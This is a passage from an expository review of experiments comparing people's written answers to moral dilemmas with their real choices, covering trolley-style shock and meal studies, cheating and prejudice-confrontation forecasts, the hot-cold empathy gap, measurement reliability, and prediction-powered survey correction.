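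This limits what any written test could achieve. Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted the first choice would have been useless for predicting the second, unless it also measured what people think about sharing a burden over time. Standard vignettes leave this out, because everyone in them starts unharmed and the story ends after one decision. But many real decisions come in a series, and a manager who assigns unpopular shifts or a hospital that postpones operations has to consider who lost out last time.

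People who switch may also have stable values. A participant who always wants to share pain equally will make opposite choices in the two rounds. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one participant explained. A researcher who recorded only the choices would wrongly conclude that such a participant had changed from a utilitarian to a deontologist within minutes.

#### The reasons participants gave

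Some participants gave reasons philosophers would expect, such as that one person in pain is better than two, or that they would not actively harm anyone. Others had different concerns. One thought the person sitting alone was already unlucky, while the pair at least had each other. Another said fate had decided who sat where, and did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

These reasons make the usual labels hard to apply. Suppose a participant leaves two people to be shocked, rather than one, because they think two people who go through something painful together suffer less overall than one person who goes through it alone. Their reasoning is utilitarian, but an experimenter who counts victims would record a deontological response.

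Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that researchers can infer reasoning from choices only if three assumptions hold. People must reason only in utilitarian or deontological ways, a given kind of reasoning must always lead to the same choice, and people must never make mistakes. The participant who left things to fate seems to violate the first assumption, and the idea that shared pain is easier to bear violates the second. In Terbeck's virtual footbridge study, some people said they had pushed the man by mistake, which violates the third.

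Participants explained their choices afterwards, so they may have thought of some of these reasons only later. But the second round provides some independent evidence that fairness mattered, because people who cared only about the number of victims or about not causing harm would have had little reason to switch.

### Lost meals and prize money

Natalie Gold, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman studied trolley-like decisions with real consequences several years before the mouse experiment. Their participants' choices affected how many meals children at an orphanage in Uganda received. As Carron and colleagues describe it, participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children and made their decision through a computer animation. If they did nothing, five children would each lose a meal. If they clicked a switch, one other child would lose a meal instead.

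In a version published in 2014, some participants made the real decision and others said what they would do. Colman and colleagues report the results, which are shown in the table alongside those for the mice.

| Decision | Would act, on paper | Acted, with real consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Take a meal from one child to spare five (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
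| Take a meal from one child to spare five (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

Real consequences made people more willing to sacrifice the one in the mouse experiment and less willing in the meal experiment. Because these differences ran in opposite directions, no general correction would turn stated choices into forecasts of behavior. Correcting for the difference would require data on the kind of harm in question.

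Colman and colleagues suggest that the kind of victim might explain the difference, or that people feel differently about distributing pain than about distributing money. Bostyn and Roets emphasize that the students with the mice faced their victims and inflicted harm, whereas the meal participants took away a benefit. The children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so they gained overall whatever participants chose. The children were also on another continent and would feel the effects weeks later. But distance and delay should make a real decision feel more like a written one, so they don't explain why fewer people clicked the switch when the meals were real.

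British participants were more willing to act than Chinese participants, by 18 percentage points on paper and 31 points in reality. A survey would have correctly predicted which group would intervene more often, but would have underestimated the difference between them.

The choice of vignette also affects whether real behavior looks more or less utilitarian than hypothetical answers. Carron and colleagues note that Gold's group had also used a standard trolley vignette, and that fewer people said they would divert the trolley than clicked the switch for the orphans. Real behavior therefore looks more utilitarian than answers to the trolley vignette, but less utilitarian than answers to a vignette about the meals. They also point out that the trolley comparison changes the victims from railway workers to children. That makes it a poor test of real consequences, but researchers make the same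 kind of comparison when they use trolley answers to predict some other decision.

#### Judging and acting when the loss is real

Gold, Pulford and Colman used the meals again in 2015 and recorded participants' moral judgments about the real decision as well as their actions. They also added a version modeled on the footbridge dilemma, in which participants could save the five children's meals only by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. As with written trolley dilemmas, more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph. However, participants' actions did not differ significantly between the two versions.

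Colman and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't prove there was no difference. Still, the study with human volunteers also found no significant effect of a more personal action, and the gap between the switch and footbridge cases seems smaller in virtual reality than in written vignettes. Together these results suggest that the best-known contrast in trolley research is stronger in people's judgments than in their actions. None of the experiments used an act nearly as violent as pushing someone off a bridge, so the effect could still be large for serious physical harm.

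In a regression model, participants' ratings of the action's rightness were related to whether they took it. Individuals' judgments therefore agreed to some extent with their own actions, even though the factors that influenced judgments in the study did not match those that influenced actions.

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked whether moral judgments change when the situation is real. In their written study, 1,215 people each read one story about a man named Peter. In some stories he could divert a runaway train from five workers to one. In others he could press a button at a game show so that one contestant, rather than five, lost their prize money. The prizes were either £200,000 or £10 each. Peter was either an onlooker, such as a passerby or a member of the studio audience, or a participant, such as a passenger or another contestant.

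Readers of the train story thought it more right for a passenger to act than for a passerby. The pattern reversed with the £200,000 prizes, where readers thought it more right for an audience member to act than for a contestant. With £10 prizes, the difference was in the same direction as with the large prizes but too weak to be conclusive.

The researchers then ran the game show in the laboratory, where quiz participants could really lose their winnings, and asked people to judge the decision as it was being made. Peter's role shifted judgments of what the decision-maker ought to do in the same direction as it had in the written train story, unlike in the written game show. His role no longer had a detectable effect on judgments of whether the action was morally right.

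Readers rated the game shows as considerably more believable than the train, at 4.2 and 4.5 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale, but the train story better predicted what people thought someone ought to do in a real game show. This evidence is limited, because the effects of role were small even on paper, and the reversal was clearest for prizes far larger than any laboratory could offer. Still, a familiar setting clearly doesn't guarantee that written judgments match judgments of the same situation when it is real.

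The game-show study compared judgments in both formats, while the mouse experiment and the 2014 meal study compared stated choices with behavior. The 2015 meal study compared judgments with behavior when both concerned a real decision. Each comparison showed some difference, so whether people judge or choose and whether the loss is real both seem to matter.

### Other people's bonuses, years later

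Dickinson tested whether written answers still predict choices four to five years later. In an earlier online study, the 301 participants had responded to six hypothetical trolley scenarios with lives at stake. They then played Dickinson's Payoff-Trolley game, in which the trolley destroyed bags of money instead of killing people.

Each bag represented another participant's $1 bonus. In 15 scenarios, the main track and the side track held different combinations of zero, one, three or five bags, and participants chose whether to pull a lever that diverted the trolley. Dickinson then formed groups at random, picked one scenario for each, and paid or withheld the other members' bonuses according to one member's choice. The decision-maker's own bonus was not at stake, so nobody could profit by destroying someone else's. The design needed no deception, because any choice might determine real payments.

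Dickinson classified people as utilitarian in the new game if they always chose the option that destroyed fewer of the strangers' bonuses. Participants who had given consistently utilitarian answers to hypothetical scenarios about deaths years earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian in the game, after adjusting for age, sex, sleepiness, generosity and performance on a reasoning test.

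Part of this link may have little to do with moral dilemmas, though, because the 13-point difference includes scenarios where one track was empty. In one, pulling the lever would save five bonuses without anyone losing one. Someone who leaves the lever alone there may be careless or indifferent, but isn't following a rule against causing harm. When Dickinson considered only scenarios with bags on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and the evidence was weaker (p = .058 on a one-sided test). Well over 80% of participants made the utilitarian choice in each of these scenarios, which left little variation to predict.

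People who had once failed to pull the lever when doing so would have saved more lives were 18 percentage points more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed in the new game. This estimate depends on very few people, because only about 5% ever let this happen.

The stakes were also tiny, as Dickinson acknowledges. Losing an unexpected dollar is very different from being shocked or killed, and participants never saw the people they affected. The study therefore shows that people are somewhat consistent over time when the losses are real but small. It is still unknown whether the same is true for large losses.

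Personality traits were less reliable predictors than past answers. In the earlier study, people who scored higher on traits such as sadism and psychopathy made more harmful choices in the hypothetical scenarios, but not when bonuses were at stake. In the mouse experiment, traits associated with approving of sacrifices in written dilemmas also didn't predict who pressed the button. Bostyn and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that students who pressed it acted out of real concern for the greater good, not a lack of empathy. But Evans and Brandt noted that the group that only read about the mice never completed the trait scales, so we can't tell from this experiment whether traits predicted the real choice less well than the hypothetical one.

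The most striking discrepancy between the hypothetical and real choices was in how they related to scores on Dickinson's test of cognitive reflection. The test has six questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and people do well if they check their first thought. People with higher scores were less likely to be consistently utilitarian in the hypothetical scenarios but more likely to be in the game with real bonuses. The written answers still partly predicted which people would minimize losses in the game.

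## When the decision-maker stands to gain, and how people forecast themselves

Trolley dilemmas leave out self-interest, because the person at the switch gains nothing from either choice. Participants in the experiments with mice and human volunteers also gained nothing by choosing who got the shock. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) argue that in most everyday moral choices, people's wish not to hurt others conflicts with something they want for themselves.

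When people have something to gain or lose, saying what they would do means predicting how they will handle temptation or pressure. They often predict this badly, and sometimes they expect to behave worse than they actually do.

### Keeping money while someone else gets shocked

FeldmanHall and colleagues gave each participant £20 and introduced them to a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. The participant learned that the stranger would get 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it. Paying nothing left the shock at the highest level, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, participants multiplied the money they had left by a random number from 1 to 10, so they could take home up to £200.

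To make this convincing, the researchers had participants sit in the stranger's chair and feel a low-level shock, which they rated 3.25 out of 10 for pain on average. During the task, participants watched what they believed was a live video of the stranger's hand, but it was a recording of real shocks the stranger had received earlier.

A separate group read a short description of the situation and said whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks. The researchers also surveyed 88 other people, 74% of whom expected participants to keep less money when the money and pain were real than when they were imaginary.

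The opposite happened. On average, the 20 people who did the real task kept £12.52, while the 26 readers said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the real task kept some money, but only 7% of the readers said they would.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers asked the question. Readers had to choose between paying everything and keeping everything. The published figures are consistent with 2 of the 26 keeping all £20 and the other 24 keeping nothing. A reader who wanted to pay £12 and keep £8 could only answer that they would pay. People in the real task could compromise because they made 20 choices on a sliding scale, and on average they spent £7.48 on easing the stranger's pain. Someone who paid to cancel every shock except one weak one would still count among the 100% who kept some money.

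Disbelief in the shocks doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the shocks, and the 15 most convinced participants still kept £11.75. Recruitment may have mattered more, because people in the real task had signed up for a study of economic decisions, while readers imagined themselves in a psychology experiment about shocks.

In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues kept the money and shocks imaginary but made the situation more detailed. One group of 63 people read a longer description. Another 18 people went through all 20 choices on a computer, and a further 15 did the same after meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock. The amount kept rose from each group to the next, and the last group kept about as much as people in the real task (p = .91). But with only 15 people in that group and 20 in the real task, the comparison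 can't rule out a difference of two or three pounds.

FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the selfishness in the real task to actual "money on the table". Their second study makes this doubtful, because the last group had no real money at stake and kept about as much as people who did. The extra detail, and perhaps the chance to compromise, seem to have changed people's answers more than real consequences did. Detail had a much smaller effect in the sacrificial vignettes.

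It is also surprising that people kept more after meeting the stranger and feeling a shock, since both experiences could have made them more generous. Perhaps the sample shock reassured them, because someone who reads about "painful electric shocks" may imagine something worse than a 3 out of 10.

The same group has repeated the real task with similar results. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2015), 17 people in a brain scanner kept £12.71 on average, with individual amounts from £3.80 to £19.00. In *Moral Chivalry* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2016), 57 people kept £12.54 on average if the victim was a man but £8.76 if the victim was a woman. These studies weren't designed to retest the gap between reading about the task and doing it, and independent replications of that gap are hard to find.

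*Moral Chivalry* also included written footbridge dilemmas. When participants had to push either a man or a woman, 88% chose the man. But when separate groups rated on a ten-point scale how willing they were to push one person, the averages were 3.3 for a man and 3.0 for a woman. The victim's sex shifted written and real choices in the same direction, but forcing a choice made the written preference look much stronger.

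Some participants who kept the money might have accepted the same shocks themselves for up to £200, so their choice doesn't necessarily show that they cared little about a stranger's pain. A newer task, used in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, can distinguish between these explanations because participants trade money against shocks to another person in half of the trials and against shocks to themselves in the other half.

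### Cheating less than forecast

People can also behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students 15 simple but tedious arithmetic problems and offered them $5 for getting at least 10 right. They told the students that, because of a software glitch, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer. The students thought nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Another group viewed the same problems one by one and predicted whether they would reveal each answer.

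The forecasters expected to cheat on 4.82 of the 15 problems on average, but the students who took the test cheated on only 0.96. These two groups had just 39 students between them, but a pilot study with 127 people also found a gap of about one standard deviation. In the pilot, forecasters gave a single estimate of how often they would cheat.

A wish to look good can't explain these forecasts, because the forecasters predicted more cheating than took place. But they may have misjudged how hard the test was, rather than their own honesty. Students who could do the sums had little reason to cheat, since they needed only 10 correct answers, whereas forecasters who only looked at the sums may have thought they would need more help. A third group took the test with no way to cheat. Their scores could have shown how hard it was, but Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould report only that group's physical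 arousal.

According to a footnote in the paper, the gap remained significant after the researchers excluded students with faulty physiological recordings, but the figures given there (F = 1.84, p ≥ .05) would mean that it didn't. This is probably a misprint, since the exclusions removed only two people from the comparison.

*Errors in Moral Forecasting* (Teper, Tullett and colleagues, 2015) again found that forecasters predicted more cheating than occurred. Inzlicht and Page-Gould worked on that study too, so it isn't an independent replication.

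### Staying silent about racism

Even when no money is at stake, people have something to gain by keeping quiet about someone's behavior, because objecting is awkward and may provoke that person.

In *Mispredicting affective and behavioral responses to racism*, Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009) studied how people react when a stranger makes a racist remark. The science writer Yong (2009) describes the experiment in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. The volunteers, none of whom were Black, each sat in a room with two actors, one Black and one white, who posed as fellow participants. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee while leaving the room. The white actor then either said nothing, said "I hate it when black people do that", or used a racial slur. After the Black actor returned, the volunteer reported their mood and picked one of the two as a partner for a word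 task.

Half of the 120 volunteers experienced this scene, and the others only heard about it and predicted their reactions. These forecasters expected the remarks to upset them a great deal, and only 10–20% said they would choose the white partner. But volunteers who heard a racist remark were no more upset than those who heard none, and 63% chose the white partner. Another group of forecasters watched a video filmed from the volunteer's point of view, but their predictions were no better. In that group, 17% said they would choose the white partner, while 73% of those who experienced the scene did.

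Volunteers who heard no remark chose the white actor nearly as often as those who heard one, so the remark seems to have made little difference, and these figures don't mean that people preferred a racist partner. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, more than half of the participants weren't white, and they were as likely as white participants to choose the white actor.

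Some of the apparent indifference may come from being in an experiment. The psychologists Smith and Mackie suggested in the Yale Daily News that forecasters thought of themselves as egalitarians, while people in the room thought of themselves as cooperative research participants who should get on with their tasks. Witnesses are not always indifferent, either. *Do dominant group members have different emotional responses* reports four studies with over 4,000 participants, in which white people who saw other white people exclude someone reported more guilt, anger and sadness when the excluded person belonged to an ethnic minority.

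Independent researchers have found a similar gap using a different measure. *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* (Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments with 1,116 people in the United States and Hungary. Participants watched what they believed was a live game. In the real condition, one player treated a minority player unfairly and sent the participant a prejudiced message, which the participant could answer. In the hypothetical conditions, participants read about this incident or saw it without being able to reply, then said whether they would have confronted the player who sent the message.

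| Target of the prejudice | Said they would confront the player | Confronted the player | Could the player retaliate later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black player (US) | 58% | 29% | Yes |
| Muslim player (US) | 50% | 45% | No |
| Roma player (Hungary) | 70% | 20% | Yes |
| Latino player (US) | 66% | 24% | Yes |

The first two forecasts are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, so they aren't strictly shares of people. The other two come from yes-or-no answers and show the largest gaps.

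The gap was small and not statistically significant in the only experiment where participants would have no further dealings with the prejudiced player. In the others, they expected to play with someone who could eliminate them or refuse to share money. Fear of retaliation may therefore partly explain the gap, but the experiments also differed in the target group and in how blatant the message was.

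Most people who failed to confront the player didn't agree with the message. In the Hungarian experiment, 125 of 182 participants continued without replying, and only 4 expressed agreement. Replying also took more effort than forecasting, because participants had to think of something to write. In the last experiment, people with strong egalitarian values were less sure how to respond when they were in the situation than when they imagined it.

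These people were more likely to say they would confront prejudice, but they were not detectably more likely to do it in any of the experiments. A questionnaire about values thus predicted another written answer but not behavior, which is a problem for the claim that individuals' written answers match their behavior. The forecasts and the behavior came from different people, so the experiments don't test whether individuals correctly forecast what they themselves would do.

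### The hot-cold empathy gap

Teper's group and FeldmanHall's both draw on economist George Loewenstein's work on the *hot-cold empathy gap*. When people are calm ("cold"), they underestimate how strongly emotion will affect them once they are aroused ("hot"). They can therefore behave either better or worse than they predicted, because a situation can arouse both a desire for the gain and a reluctance to do wrong.

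A simple model shows how. Let G be the pull of the gain in the real situation and H the reluctance to do wrong. A person takes the selfish option if G is greater than H. Someone who only imagines the situation feels a fraction *g* of the first and a fraction *h* of the second, and so predicts a selfish choice if

*g* × G > *h* × H

An example with invented numbers shows how the direction of the error depends on which feeling is harder to imagine. Suppose the real pull of the money is 8 and the reluctance is 6, so the person keeps the money. If imagining the situation preserves a quarter of the pull but half of the reluctance, the pull falls to 2 and the reluctance to 3, and the person predicts generosity. Now suppose the real pull is 4 and the reluctance is 6, so the person stays honest. If imagination preserves three-quarters of the pull but a third of the reluctance, the pull falls to 3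 and the reluctance to 2, and the person predicts cheating.

Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, applied similar reasoning to choices between spending money and facing disgusting food. If people underestimate their disgust more than the pain of paying, they should pay more to avoid the food when the choice is real, and they did. FeldmanHall's participants instead paid less to prevent shocks when the choice was real. People in the two studies had to imagine different feelings, since the shocks would hurt somebody else.

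The cheating experiments fit the hot-cold explanation best. Students who could cheat showed more physical arousal than forecasters, including more frequent jumps in the electrical conductance of their skin. More arousal went with less cheating (a correlation of −0.59 for skin conductance), but this correlation combined students who took the test with forecasters. The test takers were more aroused and cheated less than forecasters predicted, so the correlation could appear even if arousal didn't affect honesty. Doing arithmetic may also have caused some of the arousal, because skin conductance didn't differ significantly between students who could cheat and those who took the test but couldn't.

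The 2015 experiments provide better evidence because the researchers changed how aroused forecasters believed they were. Forecasters given false feedback suggesting high arousal made predictions closer to the test takers' actual behavior, while those who attributed their arousal to something unrelated predicted more cheating.

The hot-cold gap fits FeldmanHall's results less well. People reading a paragraph may find it hard to feel how tempting £200 is, but people who met the stranger and then worked through the choices with imaginary money kept about as much as those with real money. The hot-cold gap could explain this only if the staging alone made imaginary money tempting.

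Kawakami's results conflict with the usual form of the explanation, because forecasters *overestimated* how upset they would be. Volunteers who heard a racist remark reported no more distress than those who didn't, which counts against the reply that forecasters failed to anticipate some other feeling, such as embarrassment about making a scene. A safer claim is that people are bad at predicting their feelings and can err in either direction. This claim covers all three sets of results, but researchers can use it to predict the direction of an error only if they measure the relevant feelings separately.

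### What seems to set the direction

Assuming that people behave worse than they say would improve most of the forecasts about shocks and racism but make the forecasts about cheating less accurate. Students who took the test cheated on about one problem each, but the forecast was already close to five, and this assumption would raise it further.

The size of the reward is one plausible reason for the difference. FeldmanHall's participants could win up to £200, while Teper's students could win $5. Teper suggested in U.S. News & World Report's *Are We More—or Less—Moral Than We Think?* (2011) that a $100 reward might arouse feelings strong enough to override nervousness about cheating.

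It may also matter whether doing wrong requires an action. The students had to press a key to cheat, whereas the bystanders in the online games only had to stay silent. FeldmanHall's participants had to give up money to stop shocks that would otherwise go ahead. In each case, people did less than others had said they would: they cheated less, spoke up less and paid less to help. Szekeres and colleagues point out that people can excuse a failure to act more easily than a wrongful act, and so keep a good opinion of themselves.

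But inaction can't explain every mismatch between what people say they would do and what they do. Kawakami's volunteers had to choose a partner either way, and in the mouse experiment more people pressed the button than had said they would.

How much a person stands to lose by doing the right thing may matter just as much. Confronting a prejudiced player could lead to retaliation, and protecting the stranger from every shock meant giving up all the money. Being honest on the arithmetic test meant doing a few minutes of tedious work and perhaps losing $5.

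More detail doesn't reliably correct people's forecasts. Added detail brought hypothetical answers close to real ones in the money-and-shocks task, but Kawakami's video didn't have that effect, and Teper's forecasters still overestimated cheating after seeing every problem.

None of these experiments varied the reward, the sacrifice involved in doing right, and the need to act within a single task. The arithmetic test would suit this well. Researchers could offer either $5 or $100 and have the answers appear either when students press a key or unless they press one. For each version, another group would predict how they would behave.

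## How much a written answer tells about a decision

In the mouse experiment, each extra point of approval that students gave to sacrifices on paper multiplied their odds of pressing the button by 1.35. It is hard to tell from this odds ratio whether a student who strongly approved was 3 or 30 percentage points more likely to press than an average student. We can work this out with a few lines of arithmetic, and with a little more we can show how far a small number of real choices can correct a large written survey.

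### From odds ratios to probabilities

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To apply an odds ratio, one converts the probability to odds, multiplies, and converts back. Bostyn and colleagues report that 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed the button and that scores on the ten written dilemmas had a standard deviation of 0.70 points. For a student one standard deviation above average:

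1. The odds for an average student are 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25.
2. An extra 0.70 points multiplies them by 1.35^0.70, or about 1.234.
3. The new odds are 5.25 × 1.234 = 6.48.
4. The new probability is 6.48 / (1 + 6.48), or about 87%.

This treats the overall share as the probability for a student with an average score, which is close enough here. The same steps work for the students who only read about the mice.

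| | In the laboratory | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed, or said they would | 84% | 66% |
| Odds ratio per point of approval | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Odds ratio per standard deviation | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| Probability one standard deviation below average | 81% | 52% |
| Probability one standard deviation above average | 87% | 78% |
| Probability at the lowest possible score | 74% | 30% |

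One standard deviation more approval goes with a probability of pressing that is about 3 percentage points higher in the laboratory and 12 points higher on paper. Part of this difference arises because most students in the laboratory pressed anyway. If the odds ratio there had been 2.14, as it was on paper, one standard deviation would have raised the probability only from 84% to 90%.

The last row of the table matters most for predicting what a particular student will do. Without any questionnaire, the best guess is that the student will press the button, which is right 84% of the time. Even a student who found every written sacrifice absolutely inappropriate still had an estimated 74% chance of pressing, so the questionnaire never changes the guess. It can change the guess about what a student will say on paper, because students who scored below about 2.1 out of 5 were more likely to say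 they would leave the button alone than press it.

The laboratory figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.67 to 2.74, so a student one standard deviation above average could have anywhere from an 80% to a 91% chance of pressing. That is between 4 percentage points below and 7 points above the chance for an average student. At the upper end of the interval, a student with the lowest possible score would have only a 41% chance of pressing, which would make the questionnaire useful.

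Other ways of analyzing the same data give somewhat higher estimates. Evans and Brandt combined both groups, and their odds ratio of 1.68 would raise the student's probability from 84% to 88%. Plunkett and Greene's measure, which subtracts approval of refusing from approval of the sacrifice, gives about 89%.

The remaining calculations use correlations because they are more convenient than odds ratios. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and colleagues equate an odds ratio of 2.14 with a correlation of about 0.21. By the same conversion, an odds ratio of 1.35 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.27.

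### Why a single act is a noisy measure

A correlation can be low because two things are unrelated or because a researcher has measured one of them badly. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from stable differences between people, as opposed to chance influences such as a lapse of attention. It equals the correlation one would get between two equivalent measurements of the same people. Noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation toward zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*:

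observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The ten written dilemmas had a reliability of 0.86, estimated from how consistently students answered them. Nobody knows the reliability of the decision about the mice, because each student made it only once. But a single decision is like a test with one question, and one-question tests are usually poor. A standard formula (Spearman–Brown) links the reliability of a whole test to that of one question:

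reliability of *k* questions = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one question. For ten questions to reach a reliability of 0.86, *r* must be about 0.38, so a single written dilemma rated on a five-point scale was a noisy measure. A yes-or-no act carries less information than a rating, because it is recorded the same way for someone who barely decides to press and someone who never doubts it.

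Suppose the decision about the mice also had a reliability of 0.38, and that the true correlation between people's written and real leanings were 0.5. The observed correlation would be

0.5 × √(0.86 × 0.38) ≈ 0.29

Even if the true correlation were 1, the researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.57. If each student made four equivalent decisions instead of one, the reliability of the average of those decisions would rise to 0.71, and the observed correlation would rise from 0.29 to 0.39. With ten decisions, the observed correlation would be 0.43.

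Noise doesn't fully explain the weak correlation in the laboratory. Correcting for noise by dividing the observed 0.08 by 0.57 gives a true correlation of only 0.14. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the decision would need a reliability of about 0.03, which would make it almost random. The small sample is a more plausible explanation, since the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.27, would correspond to a true correlation of 0.47. The students who read about the mice also gave just one yes-or-no answer, so both groups have the problem of a single answer. The laboratory may have added some noise, such as differing doubts about whether the shock was real.

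A psychologist who asks whether written and real choices come from the same underlying tendency should correct for attenuation. The uncorrected figure is better for predicting what a person will do on one occasion, because lapses and passing moods will affect that occasion too.

Recording several decisions per person helps only if the scoring keeps the extra information. Dickinson had each participant make 15 choices about other people's bonuses, 12 of which had a clearly less harmful option. Participants counted as utilitarian only if they chose that option all 12 times. Someone with a 98% chance of choosing it each time has only a 78% chance of choosing it all 12 times (0.98^12), so about a fifth of such people would land in the other category, mostly after one or two different choices. Counting each person's utilitarian choices would probably give a more reliable measure, although most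 people would still score near the top.

### What it means when people reverse their choice

Researchers usually estimate reliability by measuring people twice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, about a third of participants changed their choice the second time, and according to Bostyn, the first decision did not help predict the second. If we treat this as a test of reliability, the reliability of a single decision would be around zero.

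The reliability of the first decision can't be zero, because the written dilemmas predicted real choices in the same studies. If it were zero, then under the attenuation formula every observed correlation with that decision would also be zero, apart from chance.

Two decisions can be unrelated even though nobody chooses at random. In an invented example, 80 of 100 participants first shock one person to spare two others, and 20 let the two be shocked. Each participant then either repeats the choice on principle or reverses it so that someone else takes a turn being shocked.

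| First choice | Then shock the one person | Then let the pair be shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Shock the one person (80) | 60 | 20 |
| Let the pair be shocked (20) | 15 | 5 |

In both rows, 75% of people shock the one person the second time, so the first choice doesn't help predict the second. In total, 35 of the 100 people switch, about the same share as in the real studies, even though all 100 followed a fixed rule.

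Measuring people twice tests reliability only if both measurements are of the same thing. The second decision about the shocks differed from the first because some of the volunteers had already been hurt. Some of the switching could still be noise, but we can't tell how much from the overall rate.

To measure reliability properly, researchers could bring the same participants back to face three new volunteers whom nobody has shocked yet. Dickinson's game avoids the problem by counting only one randomly selected scenario for payment, so nobody has already lost a bonus when the next scenario comes up.

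### Correcting a large written survey with a small number of real choices

Surveying more people doesn't correct for a difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Suppose 84% of a population would press the button, but only 66% would say so on paper. A survey of a million people would put the share at 66%, give or take 0.1 points, which is 18 points too low. Watching 30 randomly chosen people make the real choice would usually give an estimate within 13 points of the true share.

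The researcher can do better by combining the two. This requires a *paired sample*, meaning a smaller group of people who both answer the written question and make the real choice. The simplest correction is

estimate = written average in the large survey + average of (real − written) in the paired sample

If 66% of a very large survey and 64% of 300 paired participants say they would press, and 84% of the 300 then do, the estimated share of the population that would actually press is 66 + (84 − 64) = 86%. The correction assumes that the 300, who were slightly less willing than the population on paper, were also less willing in reality. If the wording raised both written percentages by 10 points, the estimate would stay the same.

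Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many other statistics, including medians and regression coefficients. It combines predictions from a machine-learning model, such as a program that classifies galaxies from images, with careful measurements of a few cases. The method makes no assumption about how accurate the predictions are, so written answers can take their place.

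Accuracy still affects how useful the correction is. When written and real choices are only weakly related, adding the written survey can make the estimate *less* precise than the 300 real choices would be on their own. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the written answers an adjustable weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = real average + λ × (written average in the survey − written average in the paired sample)

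With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the survey. (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to surveys with few human answers, describes λ = 0 as relying on the predictions alone, but in this formula λ = 0 leaves the predictions out.) The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the survey is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out.

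When the survey is very large, the best λ is the covariance of written and real choices divided by the variance of the written ones. This is the slope of a regression line that predicts real choices from written answers, and survey statisticians call the result a regression estimator. If the correlation in the example were 0.5, λ would be about 0.38 and the estimate would be 84 + 0.38 × 2, or about 84.8%.

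#### The effective sample size

How much precision the written answers add depends on their correlation with the real choices, ρ (rho). Let *n* be the number of people in the paired sample and σ² the variance of their real choices. With an unlimited number of written answers and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × (1 − ρ²) / *n*

An ordinary average of *m* real choices has a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of real choices that would be equally precise without any written answers:

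effective sample = *n* / (1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to 300 paired participants. For the simple correction, it assumes that written and real choices vary by the same amount.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample, best λ | Margin of error for a share near 50% | Effective sample, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 303 | ±5.6 points | 167 |
| 0.3 | 330 | ±5.4 points | 214 |
| 0.5 | 400 | ±4.9 points | 300 |
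| 0.8 | 833 | ±3.4 points | 750 |

At a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited written survey raises the effective sample from 300 participants to 303. The gain grows slowly at first because the formula squares the correlation. When the correlation is below 0.5, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the survey. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found a similar pattern when they estimated deforestation in the Amazon from 1,596 satellite observations. Once most of the observations were in the carefully measured sample, the simple correction was less precise than using those measurements alone, while the tuned version was more precise than either.

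In the mouse experiment, the correlation of 0.08 would raise the effective sample size from 192 real choices to 193. A correlation of 0.27, the upper end of the confidence interval, would raise it to 207. The gain may be a little larger in the studies with human volunteers. If the "moderate" link reported there is a correlation of about 0.3, the 794 participants would count as roughly 873.

The correlation between written answers and real choices can't reach 0.8 when the shares choosing an option differ a lot. Suppose 66% of a group say they will press the button and 84% of the same group later do. The correlation is highest if everyone who said they would press does so, and the other 18% of the group who press had said they would not. Even then, it is only 0.61, and 300 real choices combined with written answers give about as precise an estimate as 476 real choices alone. Combining the answers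 to several written questions into one prediction could raise that limit.

The survey also needs to be much larger than the paired sample. If *N* people answer only the written question, the effective sample becomes *n* / (1 − ρ² × *N* / (*N* + *n*)). With 300 paired participants, 3,000 others and a correlation of 0.8, it is 717, compared with 833 for a survey of unlimited size.

These figures concern averages. For predictions about individuals, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by only 13% compared with guessing the average for everyone, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40%. A survey can therefore improve a forecast for a population but be of little use for predicting what any one person in it will do.

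### What the correction assumes

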